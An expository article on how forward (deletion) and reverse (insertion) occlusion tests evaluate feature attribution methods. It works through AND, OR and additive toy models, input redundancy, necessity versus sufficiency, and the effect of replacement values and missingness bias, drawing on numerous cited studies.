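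The change from ADBECF to DEABCF has to start from a ranking that already has errors, because moving $d$ irrelevant inputs to the top of a perfect ranking pushes every relevant input down by $d$ places. This changes the reverse curve too, making it fall $d$ steps sooner. If D moves up only to second place in the perfect ranking, giving ADBCEF, the forward curve does not change, while the reverse fall moves from step 4 to step 3. A false positive shows in the forward test only if it ranks above every relevant input.

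The reverse test is therefore more informative in this model. With $r$ relevant inputs, its curve falls no later than step $n-r+1$, and it falls that late only if the relevant inputs fill the top $r$ places. A perfect reverse result thus rules out both false positives and false negatives, while a perfect forward result shows only that the top-ranked input is relevant.

The gap widens with more inputs. With 200 patches, of which 20 are relevant, a perfect ranking puts the fall at step 1 in the forward test and step 181 in the reverse test. Moving one irrelevant patch to the top of the ranking changes these to steps 2 and 180. Moving one relevant patch to the bottom leaves the forward fall at step 1 but moves the reverse fall from step 181 to step 1.

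Real occlusion curves slope because they average over many photographs. If every photograph behaved like an AND model with its own value of $a$, the average forward accuracy after $k$ steps would be the share of photographs with $a$ greater than $k$. A long flat start would then mean that irrelevant patches come first in the ranking in most photographs.

### The same names with the opposite assignment

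*Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2025) also connects a "forward" occlusion test with false positives and a "reverse" one with false negatives. This matches the wording of the standard claim, but the paper's forward test is the standard reverse test, and vice versa.

They study recordings of the power use and radiation of chips that encrypt data. A network is used to infer secret values from a recording, and an attribution scores each moment by how much it reveals about those values. Both of their tests start with the whole recording hidden. Their forward test uncovers the highest-scored moments first, so it is an insertion test, equivalent to an ordinary reverse test. Their reverse test uncovers the lowest-scored moments first, so it is equivalent to an ordinary forward test. In ordinary terms, they therefore expect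 the test that hides the least relevant moments first to respond to false positives, and the test that hides the most relevant moments first to respond to false negatives.

This is wrong for an AND model. Uncovering inputs from the top restores the output only at step $b$, when the last relevant input appears, so the result depends on the worst-ranked relevant input. Some of their data do have an AND structure. Chips often use "masking", which splits a secret into a random number and the secret combined with that number. An attacker needs both parts because neither reveals anything alone. But on the masked chips they studied, at least three such pairs reveal the same secret. When any one of several sources is enough, as in an OR model, the assignment reverses.

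The choice of reading affects how results are interpreted in practice. Gammell and colleagues measured how highly the network ranked the correct value among 256 candidates, where 1 is perfect and about 128 is chance. On one set of masked recordings, their method, ALL, averaged 104 when they uncovered the highest-scored moments first, while the best competitor averaged 95.7. When they uncovered the lowest-scored moments first, ALL had the best result of the ten methods, 127.96, which is almost exactly chance. By their reading, ALL's weakness lies among its high scores, whereas by the standard reading, it ranked some useful moments too low.

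A separate analysis, which used knowledge of the chip's internal variables, agreed better with ALL (a rank correlation of 0.60) than with any competitor (0.42 at most). This does not settle which kind of error ALL made, because the analysis measures the information the recording leaks, while the occlusion tests measure the information one network uses. Gammell and colleagues also warn that the tests may favour the competing methods, because the network used in the tests had the same design and training as the networks those methods explain.

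### Equal numbers of both errors

If we count errors by cutting the ranking at the true number of relevant inputs, an attribution always has as many false positives as false negatives. It can't have many of one and few of the other, although the claim that each test catches a different kind of error suggests it could.

Suppose $r$ inputs are relevant, and we cut the ranking after the top $r$ places, $t$ of which hold relevant inputs. The other $r-t$ top places hold irrelevant inputs, which are false positives. The other $r-t$ relevant inputs rank below the cut and are false negatives, so the two kinds of error are always equal in number. If the cut comes after $m$ inputs instead, the false positives outnumber the false negatives by $m-r$, which depends on the cut but not on the attribution.

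*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) treats attribution as a statistical test and tries 40 thresholds, from lenient to strict. A stricter threshold gives fewer false positives but misses more relevant features. Occlusion tests set no threshold, so they don't count either kind of error.

The inputs can differ in how badly they are misplaced. In the example with 20 relevant patches, if an irrelevant patch takes the top place, a strict cut counts the relevant patch now at rank 21 as a false negative, although it is only one rank too low.

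In an AND model, the forward curve shows how far down the ranking the first relevant input is, and the reverse curve shows how far down the last one is. The six-input rankings show that neither curve tracks the number of false positives or false negatives. ABDEFC and ADBECF each have one false positive and one false negative, because D is in the top three and C is not, yet their reverse curves fall at steps 1 and 2 respectively. DEABCF has two false negatives, B and C, but its reverse curve also falls at step 2.

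### One test is enough for an additive model

The opposite extreme to an AND model is a network whose class score is a sum, with each visible input adding a fixed amount. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the contributions in the order of the ranking and $T$ their total. After $k$ steps of the forward test, the score is

$$F(k) = T - (c_1 + \dots + c_k)$$

After $k$ steps of the reverse test, only the top $n-k$ inputs are visible, so

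$$R(k) = c_1 + \dots + c_{n-k} = T - F(n-k)$$

The forward and reverse tests carry exactly the same information, because anyone who has one curve can calculate the other.

Take five inputs that contribute 5, 3, 2, 0 and 0, with a total of 10. The table shows the score before the first step and after each of the five steps:

| Contributions in ranked order | Forward scores | Sum | Reverse scores | Sum |
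|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 10, 5, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 17 | 10, 10, 10, 8, 5, 0 | 43 |
| 0, 5, 3, 2, 0 | 10, 10, 5, 2, 0, 0 | 27 | 10, 10, 8, 5, 0, 0 | 33 |
| 3, 2, 0, 0, 5 | 10, 7, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 32 | 10, 5, 5, 5, 3, 0 | 28 |

Moving an input that contributes zero to the top of the ranking creates a false positive and makes both sums worse by 10. The forward sum rises from 17 to 27, and the reverse sum falls from 43 to 33. Moving the most important input to the bottom creates a false negative and makes both sums worse by 15. The changes are equal in each case because the two sums always add up to $(n+1)T$, which is 60 here.

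The sums do not even distinguish the two kinds of error. The order 0, 5, 0, 3, 2, which ranks an irrelevant input first, gives a forward sum of 32 and a reverse sum of 28, the same as the order that ranks the most important input last. The full curves for these two rankings differ, since the first forward step lowers the score by 0 in one and by 3 in the other, but the curve from either test alone is enough to distinguish them.

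*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), like many papers, presents its insertion test as a complement to its deletion test and uses the same replacement value in both. For an additive network the insertion test would be redundant, so the case for running both tests depends on how far the network is from additive. Ancona and colleagues argue that deep networks behave as linear systems only in degenerate cases, and that a single score per feature cannot capture the interactions between features.

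The result also requires the researcher to track the score rather than accuracy. Suppose the same network answers correctly only while its score is above 5, and the researcher tracks accuracy. With the perfect ranking, accuracy falls at step 1 of the forward test and step 4 of the reverse test. If an input that contributes zero is ranked first, accuracy falls at steps 2 and 3 respectively. If the most important input is ranked last, it falls at steps 2 and 1. The two errors therefore produce the same forward curve but different reverse curves.

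### Interactions between inputs

Most networks lie between the AND model and the additive model. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) proved a formula that covers all these cases. Their deletion test corresponds to the forward test and their insertion test to the reverse test.

The formula divides the output into the effects of groups of inputs. For a single input, the effect $\Delta$ is the change in output when only that input is visible, compared with a blank input. For a pair, $\Delta$ is the change when both are visible, minus what each adds alone. The effects of larger groups follow the same pattern, and together they add up to the full output. If the output for a blank input is 0 and the area is the sum of the outputs from step 0 to step $n$, then

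$$\text{forward area} = \sum_{u} \lfloor u \rfloor\, \Delta_u, \qquad \text{reverse area} = \sum_{u} (n - \lceil u \rceil + 1)\, \Delta_u$$

where $\lfloor u \rfloor$ is the best rank in group $u$ and $\lceil u \rceil$ the worst. A joint effect disappears from the forward test as soon as the test hides the group's best-ranked member, and from the reverse test as soon as it hides the worst-ranked one.

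In an AND model, a single group containing all the relevant inputs has an effect of 1, so the areas are $a$ and $n-b+1$. In an additive model, every group with an effect has only one member, so the group's best and worst ranks are the same and the two areas contain the same information. The standard claim therefore depends on joint effects, because without them the two tests cannot respond differently to the two errors.

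Hama and colleagues also calculated the expected ranks for a random ranking. In a group of $r$ inputs out of $n$, the worst rank averages $r(n+1)/(r+1)$ and, by symmetry, the best rank averages $(n+1)/(r+1)$. For an AND model with 200 patches, 20 of them relevant, a random ranking would make both curves fall at about step 9.6 on average. A perfect ranking makes the curve fall at step 1 in the forward test and step 181 in the reverse test. The forward test therefore shows little difference between a perfect ranking and a random one.

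Joint effects can also make the tests disagree when there are no false positives or false negatives at all. Hama and colleagues describe three inputs that add 3, 2 and 1 on their own, where the first two overlap. If the overlap is 1.5, the first two together add 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are then 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the Shapley ranking is 1, 2, 3. Swapping the last two inputs changes the areas as follows:

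| Ranking | Forward area (lower is better) | Reverse area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 9.5 | 11.5 |

The Shapley ranking does better in the forward test and worse in the reverse test. All three inputs are relevant, so neither result exposes the kind of error the tests are supposed to find. Placing the second input last gives a better result in the reverse test because that input adds only 0.5 once the first is visible.

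These conflicts over the best ranking cannot arise in logistic regression or naive Bayes, where the output always rises with an additive score. For these models, Hama and colleagues proved that the Shapley ranking gives the best possible reverse area. It also gives the best forward area, since hiding the largest contributions first makes the score as low as possible at every step. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) takes this result as a reason to trust the areas for sophisticated models too, because their predictions are often similar to those of simple ones. The argument is plausible for tabular data on which simple models predict well, but weaker for photographs, where they usually do not.

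Hama and colleagues then measured how closely the two tests agree for trained networks. They used the area between each curve and a straight line joining its ends, which makes a higher value better in both tests. In an additive network, the two values would be identical for every input. For a network that predicts house prices in Bangalore, they averaged over 391 houses:

| Attribution method | Forward test | Reverse test |
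|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.423 | 0.628 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.422 | 0.572 |
| Random order | −0.023 | −0.020 |

The network is clearly not additive. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients differ by 0.057 (standard error 0.007) on the reverse test but hardly at all on the forward test.

For another network, which predicted invariant mass from 16 measurements of colliding electrons, the agreement between the tests depended on the replacement values. When these came from a similar collision with a very different prediction, the two areas for KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.82 across 2,000 cases. The correlation was 0.59 when the replacement values were the average of all collisions. It was −0.28 when they came from a randomly chosen collision, so a ranking that did well in one test tended to do slightly worse in the other.

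The network and the attribution method were the same each time, so a disagreement between the tests does not necessarily indicate false positives or false negatives. Hama and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the range of the output. The predicted mass never falls below zero but can rise very high, which limits the area in one test but not the other. In the most extreme random pair, the reverse area exceeded 150, although every mass in the data lay between 2 and 110, because the network gave extreme outputs for a mixture of two collisions that was unlike anything in its training data.

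## When redundancy swaps what the two tests detect

The output of an AND model drops sharply as soon as a test hides one relevant input. Many real inputs, however, contain the same evidence more than once. A photograph may show two dogs, or a review may praise a film in five sentences. With such redundancy, hiding a relevant input does not always lower the output at once. In the extreme case, redundancy also swaps which errors each test detects.

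### The six inputs in an OR model

An OR model outputs 1 if at least one relevant input is visible and 0 otherwise. As before, let $a$ be the best rank among the relevant inputs, $b$ the worst, and $n$ the number of inputs.

The output now falls only when a test has hidden every relevant input. The forward test hides the last of them, the worst-ranked, at step $b$. The reverse test works up from the bottom of the ranking and hides its last relevant input, the best-ranked, at step $n-a+1$. These are the results for the AND model with $a$ and $b$ exchanged.

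With A, B and C relevant and D, E and F irrelevant, the four rankings from the AND example now give:

| Ranking | Best relevant rank | Worst relevant rank | Forward curve falls at step | Reverse curve falls at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDEF | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| ABDEFC | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| ADBECF | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| DEABCF | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Moving C to the bottom of the perfect ranking delays the forward fall from step 3 to step 6 but does not affect the reverse test, so only the forward test now detects this false negative. Changing ADBECF to DEABCF puts two irrelevant inputs at the top. This moves the reverse fall from step 6 to step 4 but does not affect the forward test, so only the reverse test now detects these false positives.

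With the ranking ABDEFC, the forward test hides A and B first, but C carries the same evidence and supports the prediction until the last step. A researcher who expects the forward test to detect false positives would conclude that A and B are irrelevant, when the attribution's mistake was ranking C last. In the reverse test, hiding C first changes nothing because A and B are still visible. With the ranking DEABCF, the reverse test leaves D and E until last, and they cannot support the prediction, so the output collapses early.

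The forward test is also more informative here. With 200 patches, 20 of them relevant, a perfect ranking makes the curve fall at step 20 in the forward test and step 200 in the reverse test. A random ranking makes it fall at about step 191 on average in both tests, so the reverse test hardly distinguishes a random ranking from a perfect one.

The swap occurs because the sign of the inputs' joint effect determines which error each test detects, as the formula by Hama and colleagues shows. Two duplicate inputs with ranks $r_1$ and $r_2$ each add 1 alone but also add only 1 together, so their joint effect is −1. The forward area is then $r_1 + r_2 - \min(r_1, r_2) = \max(r_1, r_2)$, the worse of the two ranks. In an AND model with two relevant inputs, the joint effect is +1 and the forward area is the better rank.

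### Conflicting labels

Published metrics already disagree about what the two tests measure:

| Source | Hiding the highest-ranked inputs | Keeping only the highest-ranked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DFKI | Correctness | Completeness |
| Li and colleagues | Completeness | Soundness |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |

The second row comes from *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines "soundness" as the share of the attribution that falls on features the network uses, which is close to what DFKI calls correctness. The two sources therefore assign the same pair of properties to opposite tests.

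DeYoung and colleagues are closer to Li's reading, because they use comprehensiveness to check whether the explanation selected all the features needed for the prediction. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) likewise describes it as a measure of how fully the marked words cover the relevant information.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) proposed Co-12, a widely used scheme of twelve desirable properties of explanations that contains both readings. In *EXCODER*'s (2026) summary of the scheme, removing features step by step tests correctness, while a "deletion check" tests completeness.

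### Soundness and completeness

Li and colleagues start from two functions. One, $\varphi(F)$, is the amount of predictive information in feature $F$, and the other, $\eta(F)$, is the attribution score. Neither can be negative. The predictive set $I$ contains every feature with $\varphi(F) > 0$, and the attributed set $A$ every feature with $\eta(F) > 0$. Writing $|S|_g$ for the sum of $g(F)$ over a set $S$, they define

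$$\text{soundness} = \frac{|A \cap I|_\eta}{|A|_\eta}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{|A \cap I|_\varphi}{|I|_\varphi}$$

Suppose four patches contain 4, 4, 2 and 0 units of information and receive scores of 6, 0, 2 and 2. Only the first and third patches are both predictive and attributed. Together they have 8 of the 10 units of score, so soundness is 0.8. They contain 6 of the 10 units of information, so completeness is 0.6. False positives, such as the fourth patch, lower soundness, while false negatives, such as the second, lower completeness.

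Nobody can observe $\varphi$ directly, so Li and colleagues assume that accuracy reflects it. They conjecture that if a fully trained network is less accurate given only the features in $F_1$ than given only those in $F_2$, then $F_1$ contains less predictive information. They build two algorithms on this conjecture.

The soundness algorithm starts with blank images and reveals features in batches, highest scores first. If a batch raises accuracy by less than a small threshold, the algorithm marks it as non-predictive. It stops when accuracy reaches a chosen level and reports how much of the revealed attribution belongs to the unmarked batches. The completeness algorithm removes every feature whose score exceeds a threshold and reports the drop in accuracy. An attribution counts as more complete if the drop is larger. Both algorithms use the size of the scores as well as their order, while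 an ordinary occlusion test uses only the order.

To see how the algorithms behave on the toy models, give the six inputs scores of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in order of rank, and reveal them one at a time. In the OR model:

- ABCDEF has a soundness of 1, because A alone restores the output.
- DEABCF has a soundness of 4/15, or 0.27, because D and E hold 11 of the 15 units of score revealed before the output recovers.
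- ABDEFC has a soundness of 1, but removing its top three inputs causes no drop, so the completeness algorithm detects that C is missing.

Each algorithm responds to the error it is meant to detect, except in the AND model. There, even the perfect ranking has a soundness of only 0.27, because A and B do not raise the output until C is added. Moving C to the bottom, which gives the ranking ABDEFC, lowers soundness further, to 1/21, although the mistake is a missed input. Removing the top three inputs of this ranking still destroys the output, so the attribution looks complete. Li and colleagues recognise that features can contribute more in combination, and reveal them in batches partly to reduce this bias, but a batch helps only if it contains the features that work together.

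Duplicate features reveal a gap in the proof for the soundness algorithm. The proof relies on two sets of features containing equal information whenever they give equal accuracy, which does not follow from the assumption. Suppose feature A or B alone raises accuracy to 50%, both together do no better, and adding C raises it to 100%. If their attribution scores are 4, 4 and 2, the algorithm marks B as non-predictive and reports a soundness of 0.6, although the network can use all three.

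The assumption itself can fail when a network accepts either of two combinations. Suppose the network answers correctly only if it sees A and B together, or C and D together. It succeeds with A and B but fails with A and C, so the assumption implies that B contains more information than C. It also succeeds with C and D but fails with B and D, which implies that C contains more information than B. No assignment of information to single features satisfies both conditions.

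Li and colleagues compared six attribution methods on ImageNet and found that none was best on both completeness and soundness. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the most influential region of an image, did well on completeness, while Grad-CAM and IBA, the method by Schulz and colleagues, did well on soundness. They recommend the more complete methods for clinical medicine, where overlooking a relevant feature can be harmful. That advice is sensible if the medical network has redundant evidence. If the network behaves like an AND model, a high completeness score may mean only that the attribution found one of the necessary features. Their check with edited attribution maps used a linear model, so it does not establish what the scores mean in either case.

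### Redundancy in photographs

In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) searched 3,923 ImageNet photographs for separate regions that could each support ResNet-50's prediction alone. Their program moves a circular window over a masked photograph, enlarges it until the network makes its original prediction, and trims away unneeded pixels. In 1,871 photographs (48%), it found at least two non-overlapping regions that each kept 90% of the original confidence. Without the confidence requirement, the number rises to 3,590 (92%), but some of those regions may support the prediction only weakly.

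In a photograph labelled "racket", two of the regions covered parts of the racket and a third covered part of the player's shorts. The network was slightly more confident when shown only the shorts (0.25) than when shown only one of the pieces of racket (about 0.23). If an attribution ranked the racket first and missed the shorts, hiding the whole racket in a forward test might well leave the network's confidence almost unchanged.

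These counts depend on the search. On the same photographs, an older program restricted to a 7 by 7 grid found more than one region in only 30%. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) also reports about 30% for 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same grid size and regions allowed to share one patch. The freer search's results suggest that 30% is too low.

Networks also differ in how they combine evidence. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, searched 5,000 photographs for the smallest sets of patches that keep at least 90% of a network's confidence. Across 13 networks, they found an average of 7 to 13 such sets per photograph, usually with 6 to 9 of the 49 patches in each. The sets can overlap, so hiding one shared patch may leave several of them incomplete.

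Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from each set and counted the subsets that still kept half of the original confidence. VGG19, an older convolutional network, had 330 such subsets per photograph, while the transformer Swin-T had 7,268. Larger sets have more subsets, but ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, had 5,360 with smaller sets than VGG19's. VGG19 therefore resembles an AND model within each set, while Swin-T loses confidence more gradually as patches are removed. They describe older convolutional networks as "disjunctive", like a logical OR between small sets. The number of sets does not fully support this, because VGG19 and ResNet-50 had fewer sets than Swin-T.

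A network of this kind is an OR of several ANDs, and the two tests can then miss an error altogether. Take the network that needs either A and B or C and D, with E and F irrelevant:

| Ranking | Forward curve falls at step | Reverse curve falls at step |
|---|---|---|
| ABCDEF | 3 | 5 |
| ABCEFD | 3 | 5 |
| ABEFCD | 5 | 5 |
| EABCDF | 4 | 4 |
| ACBDEF | 2 | 4 |

Moving D to the bottom changes neither test, because hiding C already disables the second pair and the first pair is intact at the top. Moving both C and D to the bottom affects only the forward test, as in an OR model. An irrelevant input at the top affects both tests.

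The rankings ABCDEF and ACBDEF both place every relevant input above every irrelevant one, yet each does better on one test. Keeping a complete pair, such as A and B, is the best way to preserve the answer, but hiding one member of each pair, such as A and C, is the best way to destroy it, and no ranking can do both with its first two inputs.

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, by Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, reports a similar difference in a small vision transformer. Their method, MoXI, makes one ranking by repeatedly adding the patch that most raises the network's confidence, and a second by repeatedly hiding the patch whose removal most lowers it. On 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly, showing only the top 4% of patches in the first ranking gave 90% accuracy, compared with 25% for a Shapley ranking and 2% for Grad-CAM. Hiding the top 10% in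 the second ranking cut accuracy to 16%, compared with about 79% for Grad-CAM.

MoXI searches directly for patches that score well on each test, so its lead is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that it chose different patches for the two tests. To restore the answer "duck", it chose parts of both the duck and the sea, whereas the patches it hid to destroy an answer were mainly on the object.

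### Redundancy in text and measurements over time

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" is hidden, the second sentence still shows the reviewer's opinion. But a network may not use this redundancy. If it uses only "great", hiding that word changes its answer, and a low score for "liked" is correct.

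To fix this, they recompute the scores after each round of hiding, so that a duplicate can rise in the ranking once its partner is gone, and they retrain the network each time. On medical records about diabetes, which average over 2,000 tokens and contain many repetitions, gradient scores beat a random order only when they recomputed the ranking. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also recommends recomputing for this reason. However, the test then no longer checks the one ranking a user would see for the intact text.

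The ERASER results suggest that long texts are more redundant for a fixed network too. DeYoung and colleagues hid or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. Two of their datasets contrast well. One consists of film reviews, and the other, e-SNLI, asks whether one short sentence follows from another:

| Dataset | Average tokens | Ranking | Fall after hiding top tokens | Fall after keeping only top tokens |
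|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 774 | LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | 774 | Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | 16 | LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | 16 | Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

In the film reviews, the words LIME ranked highest were nearly enough to preserve the prediction, but hiding them lowered its probability fairly little, as we would expect if the evidence were redundant. In e-SNLI, hiding the top words lowered the probability much more, even though the texts are short and the same percentages remove far fewer words. Part of the difference may be that the film reviews have only two classes, which leaves the probability less room to fall.

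*TempShap* (2026) reports the same difficulty in forecasting. On weather data with many overlapping measurements, it compared a ranking based on Shapley values, which share credit between duplicates, with rankings from leave-one-out scores and PAX-TS. In the forward test, hiding more measurements in Shapley order kept making the forecast worse, while the damage from the other two rankings levelled off. The methods nearly tied on the ETTh1 dataset. Redundancy does not fully explain the gap on the weather data, because the Shapley ranking did only about as well as PAX-TS when the values were ranked by absolute size.

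Shapley-based programs can still miss duplicates. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) warns that SHAP and related methods may give unequal scores to perfectly redundant features. Exact Shapley values are equal when a network uses two inputs identically, but sampling error can make the estimates differ, and a trained network may rely on one copy more than the other.

### Necessity and sufficiency

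The two tests have a more direct interpretation that does not depend on whether the network resembles an AND or an OR model. A set of inputs is necessary if hiding it changes the network's answer, and sufficient if the network gives the same answer when only that set is visible. The forward test shows after $k$ steps whether the top $k$ inputs are necessary, and the reverse test shows after $n-k$ steps whether they are sufficient.

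With A, B and C as the relevant inputs, the smallest sets of each kind are:

| Model | Smallest sufficient sets | Smallest necessary sets |
|---|---|---|
| AND | ABC | A, B or C alone |
| OR | A, B or C alone | ABC |

The test that requires the complete set ABC detects a missed input. This is the sufficiency test in an AND model and the necessity test in an OR model, so both DFKI and Li and colleagues can be right about completeness. The other test detects irrelevant inputs at the top of the ranking, because it needs only one relevant input and they delay it from reaching one.

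Whether a missed duplicate is a mistake also depends on the question. Sumiyasu and colleagues use a task in which a network adds up the numbers it sees, counting repeated numbers once. For the digits 9, 9, 5 and 3, the answer is 17. If we want the smallest sufficient set, the second 9 belongs at the bottom of the ranking, because 9, 5 and 3 already give 17. If we want to know what must be removed before the network stops counting the 9, both copies matter, and ranking one last is a false negative.

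*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) found that sufficient sets in photographs averaged about 4% of the image across three networks. Sets that were also necessary and reproduced the original confidence averaged about 53%. The confidence requirement accounts for some of this gap. In one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient set preserved the label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image.

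Some attribution methods aim for both properties at once. In *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023) train a program to select a fixed number of image blocks. They reward selections that preserve the prediction and penalise those whose leftover blocks could also preserve it. But when there are more duplicates than the program may select, the leftover blocks can always preserve the prediction.

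Necessity and sufficiency can also produce different rankings of single features. In an AND model with several relevant inputs, changing any one of them changes the answer, but none is enough alone. The reverse holds in an OR model, where changing one input has no effect because each is enough alone. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties for eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models either matched clients with financial advisers or rated the risk of prompts, and named the three features that had influenced them most. To measure necessity, the researchers changed one feature and checked how often the output changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept one feature, removed the other changeable ones, and checked how often the output stayed the same.

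For the named features, the correlation between the two orderings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across models in the adviser task and from 0.38 to 0.87 in the risk task. Rankings of only three features give noisy correlations, but each task had 100 cases. The low values in the adviser task suggest that the two properties often belong to different facts about a client.

Passing a reverse test is also weaker evidence than the word "sufficient" suggests. Kelly and Chockler show a set of pixels that ResNet-50 labels "ladybug", the same label it gives the full photograph. Uncovering at most 20 more pixels changes the label to a kind of newt. A set that preserves the prediction against one masked background can therefore fail to preserve it against another.

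*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) distinguishes "deletion sufficiency", where the prediction stays the same when other parts of the input are deleted, from full sufficiency, where it must stay the same for every input that contains the selected part. The whole input is always deletion sufficient, so every ranking passes if enough of the input remains visible. Only the number of parts needed can separate good rankings from bad ones.

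For some classes, even that number is uninformative. Suppose a network correctly recognises graphs without cycles. Deleting nodes from such a graph cannot create a cycle, so keeping any single node is enough to preserve the network's answer. Every ranking of the nodes therefore gets a perfect result in the reverse test and the worst possible result in the forward test.

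## What replaces an occluded input

A convolutional network applies its filters across the whole input grid and needs a number at every position, so a researcher who occludes part of an image, such as a dog's face, must fill that region with other values. The network processes these values like any other part of the image.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, consider black an arbitrary replacement when only part of the picture is black or when the network has bias terms. They trace its popularity to the idea that inputs near zero, the value of a black pixel, are neutral for a simple model.

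Even in a linear model, the correct ranking depends on the replacement. In the saver example, the two investments return 1.05 and 10 per unit. Setting each invested sum to zero ranks the first investment higher. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each sum instead changes the capital by 0.525 and 5 on average, so the second ranks higher.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) extends this contrast to all linear models. With zero as the replacement, the best forward ranking orders inputs by weight times value, as integrated gradients and occlusion maps do. When noise is added instead, the best ranking uses only the weights, as a plain gradient does. The paper's proof for the noise case puts the largest weight first, but this order is reversed, because adding a positive amount to an input with a positive weight raises the output. The order would be correct if the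 noise were subtracted. Either way, the best ranking depends on the replacement, even though a linear model does not respond erratically to any input.

### Common replacements

| Replacement | What fills the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | The average colour of the dataset | Adds sharp edges; hides little where the photograph already has that colour |
| Colour from the same photograph | One colour, drawn at random | Adds sharp edges |
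| Blur | A smoothed copy of the hidden region | Leaves coarse shapes and colours |
| Another image's patch | Part of a random training photograph | May show evidence for another class |
| Classical inpainting | Colours extended from the surrounding pixels | Struggles with large gaps |
| Diffusion model | Generated content that fits the visible part | Slow; may restore the hidden evidence |
| Dropped tokens | Nothing | Works only for networks such as transformers |

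Blur is a popular replacement because it adds no sharp edges. Jiang and colleagues explain that a blurred patch therefore stays closer to the natural images the network trained on.

Blücher and colleagues divide the options by whether the replacement takes account of the visible part of the image. If $x_S$ is the visible part and $z$ the replacement, the ideal output after hiding is an average:

$$f_c(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[f_c(x_S, z)\big]$$

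A marginal replacement draws $z$ from $p(z)$, the distribution across images in general, regardless of what is still visible. A patch from a random training photograph is one example. A conditional replacement draws $z$ from $p(z \mid x_S)$, the distribution of content likely to appear next to the visible part, which a diffusion model approximates. Averaging over many draws would reduce the influence of any single patch, but ten draws require ten times as many runs.

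The choice of replacement affects what information an occlusion test removes. If a diffusion model can infer a dog's left ear from the right one, it will paint the left ear back, and hiding that ear will have little effect on the network's output. Conditional replacement of this kind adds to the redundancy already in the photograph, while marginal replacement breaks the link between the two ears.

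Transformers can run without the occluded patches. Each patch's token also encodes its position, so the occluded patches' tokens can be deleted and the network run on the rest. A related technique, attention masking, keeps these tokens but stops the other tokens from using them. Blücher and colleagues compared deleting tokens with the five other replacements they tested on a vision transformer. Diffusion gave the closest results to deletion, both in the final probabilities and in the network's internal activity. They count this in favour of diffusion for networks that cannot skip patches, though they made the comparison on only one transformer.

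### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for the systematic effect of replacement pixels on a network's predictions. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs by blacking them out for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

When a random half of each photograph was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid of black squares resembles a crossword puzzle. The transformer's predictions remained spread almost evenly over the classes. For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" depending on which patches were black, while the transformer predicted "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once.

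The order in which patches were blacked out mattered less than it should have. Even in a reverse test, which removes the least relevant patches first, ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly. Once a quarter of the photograph was black, its new predictions had little to do with the original class, as measured by distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning.

They then ran a forward test on four sets of LIME explanations for each network: its own, those of a copy trained from a different random start, those of the other type of network, and random ones. On ResNet-50, hiding the patches ranked highest changed the answers at about the same rate for all four sets. On the transformer, the network's own explanations changed the answers most often, the copy's came second, and the other two had little effect. LIME also hides patches to compute its scores, so the black pixels may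 have spoiled ResNet-50's explanations as well as the test of them. ResNet-50's LIME explanations made with eight different replacement colours agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would.

Missingness bias can be expressed as a single number. Let $p_c$ be the share of intact inputs that the network assigns to class $c$, and $p'_c$ the share after hiding random features. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

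$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_c p'_c \ln \frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

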